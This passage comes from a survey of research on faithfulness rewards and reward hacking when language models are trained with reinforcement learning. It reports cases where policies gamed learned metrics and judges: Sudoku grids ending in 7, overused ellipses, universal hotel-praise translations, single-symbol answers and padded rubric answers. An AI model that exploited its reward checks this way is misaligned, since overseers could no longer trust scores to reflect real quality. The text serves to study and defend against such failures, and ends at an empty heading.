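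VERITAS adds two small rewards to the one for a correct answer. The first, with a weight of 0.05, is for the link from information to thought. To score it, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce yes-or-no verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second, with a weight of 0.02, is for the link from thought to answer, and needs only a string match to check whether the answer appears in the last thought. The link from thought to search gets no reward because the agents the researchers examined first already did well on it.

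| Reward | Correct answers | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Plus information to thought | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Plus thought to answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

Rewarding the use of retrieved information improved both links and gave the highest accuracy. The accuracy gain was small, but three repeats of this version all scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

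The middle column is less certain because the same 14-billion-parameter model issued the reward and measured the result. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided this circularity by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate judge, but that applies only to their study of the earlier agents. The reward model agreed with one author's labels on 91 of 100 examples, but its accuracy depended on how the agent wrote. On one question set, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0% of the original Search-R1's thoughts but only 73.2% of the formatting variant's, and it scored the variant too generously. VERITAS also changes how the agent writes, so a separate judge is needed to confirm the nine-point gain.

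Zhou and colleagues introduced the faithfulness rewards gradually, after a first pass through the training data with only the outcome reward. Applying the information-to-thought reward from the start instead raised faithfulness from 69.7% to 76.6% but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but it could also be a genuine trade-off, since accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's. On 2Wiki, a hard set of multi-document questions, the gradual version barely improved faithfulness over Search-R1 (35.4% against 34.9%), while the immediate version reached 59.5%. Testing whether that gain reflects more faithful reasoning would require a judge that was not used in training.

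### Two methods called FaithRL

Two teams published methods called FaithRL in February 2026. Both give the model its documents instead of having it search, and both assign credit to individual reasoning steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) trained reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) trained general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and also taught them when to say "I don't know".

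#### Nie and colleagues: restart before the unsupported sentence

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6.0% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. As outcome-only training continued, its answers became more faithful and its reasoning less faithful.

Nie and colleagues then tested whether such errors matter when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported statements in those chains. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are worst cases, because the researchers generated five questions for each example and kept the one that caused the most errors.

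During training, a small classifier, HHEM-2.1, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the documents. The program removes the first unsupported sentence and everything after it, then has the policy continue again from the remaining text. GRPO then compares the two versions. Suppose the original ends in a wrong answer and scores −1, while the new version ends in a right one and scores +1. Their shared opening receives both scores, which cancel out, so the update acts on the sentences after the cut.

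The sentences also receive direct rewards. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence earns 1 and each unsupported one earns −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain gets −1.

The policy could exploit the direct reward by writing true sentences that added nothing. To prevent this, the program compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, it deducts 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second, and so on, until a repetition earns nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated phrases.

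The averages over five question sets were:

| Model | Training | Supported answers | Overlap with gold answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 81.3% | 60.2 |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 80.0% | 63.7 |
| | Nie and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
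| | Outcome-only GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | Nie and colleagues' method | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Outcome-only training made the DeepSeek model's answers better supported but less accurate. It made both Qwen models slightly more accurate and less faithful.

Most of the new method's gain in faithfulness came from restarting the reasoning. Without the restarts, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, only one point above the untrained model, though its F1 still rose to 54.3. Removing the penalty for repeating earlier sentences lowered faithfulness by about two points and F1 by about one.

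The reasoning improved too. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning chains fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B, which was not used in the reward, judged which sentences were unsupported. The researchers report no human study of the finished chains, and they name the biases of language-model judges as a limitation.

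#### Gui and colleagues: set the reward by the model's starting point

Gui and colleagues first measure how often the untrained model is correct ($x_0$) and how often it gives a wrong answer ($y_0$). Saying "I don't know" counts as correct when the documents lack the answer. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct response,} \\ 0 & \text{for declining an answerable question,} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

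The untrained model's average reward is $x_0y_0 - y_0x_0 = 0$. On a question that the documents answer, answering earns more on average than refusing when the model's chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. With the starting rates on MuSiQue, the training dataset, this threshold is 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B. The threshold is therefore higher for the more reliable model, whereas Ground-GRPO used the same refusal rewards for every model.

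This reward, called geometric, applies to the whole response. A verifier then checks whether each step uses only the evidence that the dataset marks as necessary. Training makes only the supported steps more probable when a response scores above its group's average, and only the unsupported steps less probable when it scores below. The table compares this method with the other approaches, assuming that right answers score above average and wrong ones below.

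| Step | Outcome-only GRPO | Nie and colleagues (direct rewards) | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, right answer | Reinforced | Reinforced | Reinforced |
| Unsupported, right answer | Reinforced | Penalised | Unchanged |
| Supported, wrong answer | Penalised | Penalised | Unchanged |
| Unsupported, wrong answer | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |

The two teams also define support differently. A true but irrelevant sentence from the documents passes Nie and colleagues' check, so they need a penalty for uninformative steps. That sentence fails Gui and colleagues' check, but their check works only on data with annotated evidence and, as they define it, would pass a sentence that uses no evidence at all.

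The results below are averages over three sets of multi-document questions, including some that the documents don't answer.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.3% | 30.4% |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| | Gui and colleagues' method | 84.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| | Gui and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 7.3% |

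Gui and colleagues prefer a "truthful helpfulness score", equal to $x_1 - (x_0/y_0)\,y_1$, where $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the rates after training. This is the average reward divided by $y_0$, so a high score mainly confirms that training raised the reward it was optimizing. The separate rates are more informative. Wrong answers fell sharply for both models, but correct answers rose only for Llama.

For Qwen, the geometric reward alone produced most of that drop, lowering wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. Step weighting alone lowered wrong answers only to 12.0% and reduced correctness by five points. Combining the geometric reward with step weighting brought correctness almost back to its level under outcome-only GRPO.

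The share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Under outcome-only GRPO it stayed roughly level, whereas the medical agent and Nie and colleagues' models showed declines. One possible reason for the difference is that some training questions had no answer in the documents, so an answer from memory counted as wrong. Training rewarded supported steps, and the 82.5% was measured on the training questions. On mathematics problems, where a language model compared the steps with worked solutions, the gain was much smaller, at 6.5 points.

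### A supported step may not have produced the answer

All these rewards compare one piece of text with another, so a model could choose an answer from memory, then write steps that the documents support, and still receive the full faithfulness reward. VERITAS's string match is especially easy to satisfy this way because the last thought only has to mention the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether the reasoning influences the answer. They cut a chain of $T$ tokens after each token $k$ and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, the causal importance of the reasoning is

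$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

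A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to follow. The researchers remove the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning is sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 kinds, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well or better, so the written reasoning had contributed little. The puzzles involve no retrieved documents, so the rates may differ for search agents.

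Adding both measures to the reward raised them without lowering accuracy, but the same measures then serve as both reward and test. A policy could also raise its causal importance by keeping its answer uncertain until the end of the chain, even if the steps were poor. The sufficiency reward should discourage this because it depends on another model being able to use the reasoning.

Nie and colleagues addressed part of the problem by removing steps to find which ones mattered most for the answer. Among those steps, the unsupported share fell from 19.3% to 5.0% when the DeepSeek model answered correctly.

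Chen and colleagues tested whether the retrieved evidence affected MedAgent-R1's answers by giving the agent search results from unrelated questions, or none at all.

| Training | Correct with unrelated results | Correct with no results |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Faithfulness reward added | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With proper search results, the two models trained with reinforcement learning had almost the same accuracy, about 75%. Without useful evidence, the model trained for faithfulness lost far more accuracy, though the exact drops are uncertain because the 75% figure comes from the full benchmarks, while the table covers 800 questions. The larger drop suggests that this model's answers depended on what it retrieved. That dependence also makes it more vulnerable when a search fails.

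The test changes the documents but does not show whether the cited claims led to the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce only grounding. Cutting the agent's reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles, would test more directly whether the answer depended on those claims.

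## An accurate learned metric that ruins the generator

In the cases so far, researchers could only estimate the true quality of an output, using human raters or another model. Pang and colleagues instead trained a generator on Sudoku, where a short program can check every answer. Their experiments show how a metric can be almost perfectly accurate and still ruin the model trained on it, through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the metric measuring faithfulness. They can't show how often large language models fail this way, because the generator has only 43,000 parameters and writes digits instead of sentences.

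A finished Sudoku grid is valid if no digit repeats within a row, a column or a 3×3 block. The researchers wrote each grid row by row as a sequence of 81 digits. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and wrote the rest. A small neural network, trained on grids labelled valid or invalid, estimated the probability that the result was valid, and this estimate was the reward. The generator learned first by imitation and then by a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty.

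Pang and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different flaw planted in the classifier's training data. Each flaw represents one way a learned metric can come to reward bad outputs.

| Flaw in the classifier's data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Average reward in training | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic labelling errors | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| An accidental correlation | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
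| Some kinds of output missing | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

(The middle row covers only the first 1,500 training steps.)

### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

The first classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Five hundred of the "valid" labels (0.05% of the data) were wrong, and those 500 grids were the only ones that ended in 7. The setup imitates annotators who consistently misjudge one kind of text.

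The classifier then accepted every one of 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7. The held-out test did not detect this because only about 25 of its 50,000 grids would have ended in 7, and their labels contained the same error, so accepting them counted as correct.

After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's outputs ended in 7. A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The bad grids made up one in a thousand of its examples, so they had little influence.

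### How the search for reward spreads a rare error

Training can turn such a rare error into the usual output in a few steps:

1. The policy samples an output ending in 7. If it ends in 7 as often as the grids it imitated, this happens about once in a thousand outputs.
2. The classifier gives this output a reward close to 1, even if the grid is invalid. If the classifier judges the other outputs correctly, their average is about 0.75, so the advantage is about +0.25.
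3. The update makes a final 7 more probable. The generator uses the same parameters for every puzzle, so a final 7 becomes more probable on other puzzles too.
4. More samples now end in 7, and each one pushes the policy further in the same direction.
5. Once an output ends in 7, the other digits hardly affect its reward, so training no longer encourages the generator to get them right.

The fourth step makes the process speed up. In a simplified policy, one parameter sets the log-odds of ending in 7. If $q$ is the current probability and $\Delta$ is the extra reward for a 7, the average update is proportional to $q(1-q)\Delta$. The update is 250 times as large at $q = 0.5$ as at $q = 0.001$.

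A valid grid also earns a reward close to 1, so the generator could have improved by solving more puzzles. But each puzzle needs different digits, while a final 7 earns a high reward on all of them. The collapse came early, since the share of valid grids stayed below 15% in every 2,000-step average.

### Correct labels with an accidental pattern

The second experiment had no wrong labels. Its classifier learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The last nine digits are the grid's bottom row, so no digit repeats among them in a valid grid. At least one digit repeated there in 99.9% of the invalid grids, as expected, since nine random digits all differ with a probability of $9!/9^9 \approx 0.09\%$. A classifier that checked only the bottom row would be right on about 99.95% of this data.

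The trained classifier appears to have relied heavily on this shortcut. It scored the generator's early outputs as follows.

| Last nine digits | Valid outputs | Average reward | Invalid outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 9,638 | 0.999 | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Some repeats | 0 | – | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Of the outputs without repeats, 92.8% were invalid. Almost all of the training signal came from the bottom row. Invalid grids received 0.313 more reward on average if their last nine digits didn't repeat, while being valid added only another 0.016.

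Pang and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they trained a model to translate Chinese into English. Experts had marked the most serious errors in a set of existing translations, up to five in each. A classifier learned from these marks to estimate the probability that each word was free of error, and the translation model received this estimate as a reward for every word it generated.

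The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, presumably because most were fine in context. The classifier learned to give an ellipsis a reward close to 1 wherever it appeared. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters, and BLEU, which had been 23.1 after imitation learning, never exceeded 21.0.

The translator overused other words in other runs. One was "conduct", which the experts had left unmarked about 95% of the time. Where the reference said that 66 countries had reported evidence of Zika transmission, the output said they had "been able to conduct the evidence".

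### Outputs unlike the metric's training data

In the third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits. It had no training labels for grids ending in other digits, and the held-out test didn't contain any.

In one summarisation experiment, a model had to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and the reward was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer. An article may technically entail such a fragment, but the shortest summary that annotators had judged for the classifier's training data had seven tokens.

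Pang and colleagues also trained a German–English translator on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. The translator's BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became more repetitive. During training, highly repetitive translations of these passages received an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were as repetitive as the highly repetitive ones.

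Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, saw a more extreme failure when they trained an English–German translator to score well on BLEURT. Its two most frequent outputs, which differed only in one capital letter, made up over a third of the 3,003 test translations. Both praised a hotel's location and staff, whatever the English text was about. This praise scores 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference is just "123". Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the many hotel reviews in the translation data. Training with BLEURT did not cause this failure for translation into English, and two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, were more robust in all the language pairs.

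### What the KL penalty and other fixes cured

All of Pang and colleagues' experiments included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone didn't prevent these failures. But the Sudoku runs were a poor test of the penalty because the researchers, to demonstrate the problem, chose the penalty weight that gave the highest reward on validation data. That method favours weights that permit hacking.

A rough calculation for the first experiment shows why. If one in a thousand of the anchor model's outputs ends in 7, a policy whose outputs all end in 7 incurs a penalty of at least $\beta \log 1000 \approx 6.9\beta$. That is 0.07 at the smallest weight tested (0.01) and 0.69 at the largest (0.1). The extra reward for ending in 7 is about 0.25, which exceeds the penalty at the smallest weight but not at the largest. A developer who chooses the weight that gives the highest reward will therefore tend to choose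 one that is too small.

A larger penalty weight is not always enough. The ellipses spread at a weight of 0.1, and repetition remained a problem in the BLEURT experiment even at large weights. The penalty also relies on a good anchor model, but models trained by imitation can be biased towards outputs that are too short or repetitive.

Pang and colleagues discuss other fixes without testing them. One is to train a second classifier to tell the generator's outputs from human-written ones, and to penalise outputs it identifies as generated. Another is to keep collecting human ratings of the latest outputs and retraining the metric on them. This should help with unfamiliar outputs, because it adds labels for the kinds of output the policy now produces. It would not help with systematic labelling errors if the new annotators made the same mistake.

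Blocking individual words is less promising, because Pang and colleagues expect the model to find others. A later experiment, described in the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), partly supports them. Researchers retrained a language-model judge on the meaningless words and symbols that had fooled it, and this prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen. But a new search found other such words and symbols that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

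### A claim checker that passes vague claims

The same failure could occur with a claim-checking reward. Suppose a checker correctly judges 98% of specific claims, such as "profits fell by 12% in March", but passes every vague claim, such as "the company faced challenges", whether or not the source supports it. In its validation data, 1% of claims are vague, and half of those are unsupported.

The policy's specific claims are supported 80% of the time and its vague claims 50% of the time. The reward is the share of claims that pass.

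| Share of claims that are vague | Reward | Claims actually supported | Checker's accuracy on these claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 79.7% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 51.5% | 52.4% |

The checker never changes, but its accuracy falls from 97.5% to 52.4% because the policy writes more of the claims that the checker judges badly. Correcting the fault completely would have raised the checker's accuracy on the validation data by only half a percentage point, so a developer comparing two checkers could easily overlook the fault.

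Any of the three flaws could produce this checker. Annotators might accept vague claims as supported, in which case the held-out labels would be wrong too and measured accuracy would be 98%. The vague claims in the data might all be supported, or the data might contain no vague claims. The first flaw needs clearer instructions for annotators, the second needs unsupported vague claims added to the data, and the third needs labels on the policy's own outputs.

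With better labels, the policy could still pad its answers with true but vague claims, as Xilun Chen's models did with general statements. Real checkers also miss some errors, such as the small additions that Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier accepted.

### When a reward counts as hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Switching from the imitation model to the model that ends its grids in 7 almost certainly does this.

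Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are allowed. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice with a higher proxy score leaves fewer rooms clean.

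The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only one time in ten, scores 0.1 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no non-trivial proxy is unhackable over a sufficiently rich set of policies, such as the set of all stochastic policies, but that one does exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. Pang and colleagues summarise the theory as ruling out every non-trivial unhackable proxy, without this restriction. The impossibility result is still the relevant one for language models, because they sample words at random and training can adjust the probabilities continuously.

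Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts a reward as hackable if the two rewards rank any pair of policies differently, even if training would never reach either policy.

### Why held-out accuracy says little about safety

Held-out accuracy is an average over ordinary outputs, so a rare error barely affects it, even if the policy can learn to trigger that error at will. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that making a metric for mathematics more accurate did not prevent the policy from exploiting it. They fine-tuned a language model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. When they used the model in the reward, the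 reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish.

The less accurate original stayed reliable under the same training, although it accepted 23.6% of empty symbols in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but a third verifier had both. It was more accurate than the other two and also stayed reliable during training. It gives its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning that a strange answer could derail.

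Results for reward models trained on human preferences are similar. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the reward model with the highest validation error was not exploited, while some with lower errors were. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it.

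Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker to see which ones do damage. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, so Pang and colleagues' mechanism is not limited to tiny networks. Reversing verdicts at random mostly slowed learning. (Gupta and Joshi note that random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length and a KL penalty.)

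Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word did more harm, and the harm depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up a result.

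Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how often the untrained model produces a pattern and whether the pattern tends to accompany right answers. Common patterns that accompany wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones usually faded. The final 7 in Sudoku was a rare error that spread, possibly because a single digit is so easy to produce.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well models trained on it would do. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and models trained on it stopped improving early. The researchers then limited the wrong answers it accepted to those on one side of the right answer. This halved the accepted range, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction.

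Using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off. The runs that collapsed needed it at every second step, and even then most models kept producing the pattern alongside correct reasoning. No exact checker exists for faithfulness, so the nearest equivalent would be careful human ratings of the policy's current outputs.

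## Rubric rewards: what changes when the judge is weak or strong

Developers who use a language model as the verifier can often choose between a cheap judge and a more accurate but more expensive one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with each kind of judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward doesn't measure faithfulness, and the judge has no source document to check against, so the experiments help show whether the failures in the earlier cases are specific to faithfulness metrics.

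A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about anaemia in pregnancy might give 5 points for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, 3 for listing at least three symptoms, and 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

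### Two judges and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a small KL penalty, separately on medical and science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not part of the reward.

Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers.

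| Questions | Judge | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. The strong judge was therefore roughly as good as a panel member on this test, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

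### The exploitation rate

A model's reward can rise because its answers improve or because the judge makes more mistakes in its favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. For each criterion, let $w$ be its weight. Let $N$ be 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't at the last checkpoint, and $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

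$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

summed over all criteria and test prompts.

In the anaemia example, suppose that at the last checkpoint the judge credited only the advice to see a doctor, and that it now credits every criterion. The answer lists only two symptoms, so the whole panel rejects the symptoms criterion. The newly credited criteria are worth 8 points, 3 of them credited wrongly, so the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. This is a cautious estimate, because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

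### What happened during training

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

The starting value is 39%, even though the judge wrongly credits only 10.3% of criteria, because the untrained model met few medical criteria. The panel scored it at just 0.25, so wrong credits already made up roughly a third of the judge's credits.

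The weak judge's reward rose sharply and was still near its peak when training ended, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. The table shows the medical runs, with scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

| Training step | Panel reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
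| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak judge still produced a better model by these measures than no training. In the second half of training, however, the reward kept rising while the HealthBench score fell. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its HealthBench gain, but the scores in the table imply 19%. With the strong judge, the panel's reward followed the training reward closely.

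A larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

### Which criteria the judges credited wrongly

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis for each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into types.

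| What the judge accepted | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| One part of a criterion that required several | 32.9% |
| Fewer items than the criterion required | 3.1% |
| A statement that the answer only implied | 17.9% |
| A claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
| A related but different concept | 8.3% |
| The right topic without the specific claim | 21.1% |

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from weaknesses particular to one model. A claim checker could make similar mistakes, for example by passing a sentence when the source supports only half of it.

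### Higher rubric scores, lower ratings

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, the researchers compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model. When the panel graded by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models rated the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

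| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. During training, the share of wanted content in the answers rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers alone rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

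With those weights, a longer answer can easily score higher despite its errors. Suppose a rubric has nine one-point criteria for content and one for containing no false statements. An extra paragraph that meets two more content criteria but includes a false statement raises the reward by 0.1.

The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret. When answers to the same question met more of the content criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but not a larger share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The judges' instructions tied the correctness rating to the number of errors and told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. A metric based on the share of correct claims might have shown little change. The instructions also made conciseness one of the five qualities, so the judges' preference for the original model partly reflects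 how the researchers defined quality. Ratings from doctors or patients would be better evidence.

The strong judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points with the weak judge to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version. The researchers didn't test whether putting more weight on avoiding errors would close the gap.

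### The origin of these curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier tracked a training reward against a stronger one. Both rewards came from reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a policy to score well on a proxy and also recorded its gold score.

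The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the score peaks at $d^{*} = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^{*}$.

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.15$, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.79, when $d^{*} = e^{1.67} \approx 5.3$ and the KL divergence is about 28. By a divergence of about 207, the whole gain is lost.

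Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$. In the illustration, lowering $b$ to 0.12 moves the peak to a divergence of about 106 and raises its height to 1.24.

| KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.15 | Gold score, b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 28 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| 106 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| 207 | 0.00 | 1.15 |

The two proxies look alike early in training and differ greatly only once the policy has moved far from its starting point. The strong rubric judge had an effect similar to that of a larger proxy, since its curve showed no clear decline by the end of training.

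Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects one. Here the gold score followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$, with different constants. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then whenever the proxy score rises, the gold score rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, the same problem that Pang and colleagues produced in Sudoku.

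In this setup, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. The authors warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model is also a stand-in for people, so the curves can't capture errors in human labels.

### What later work confirmed and revised

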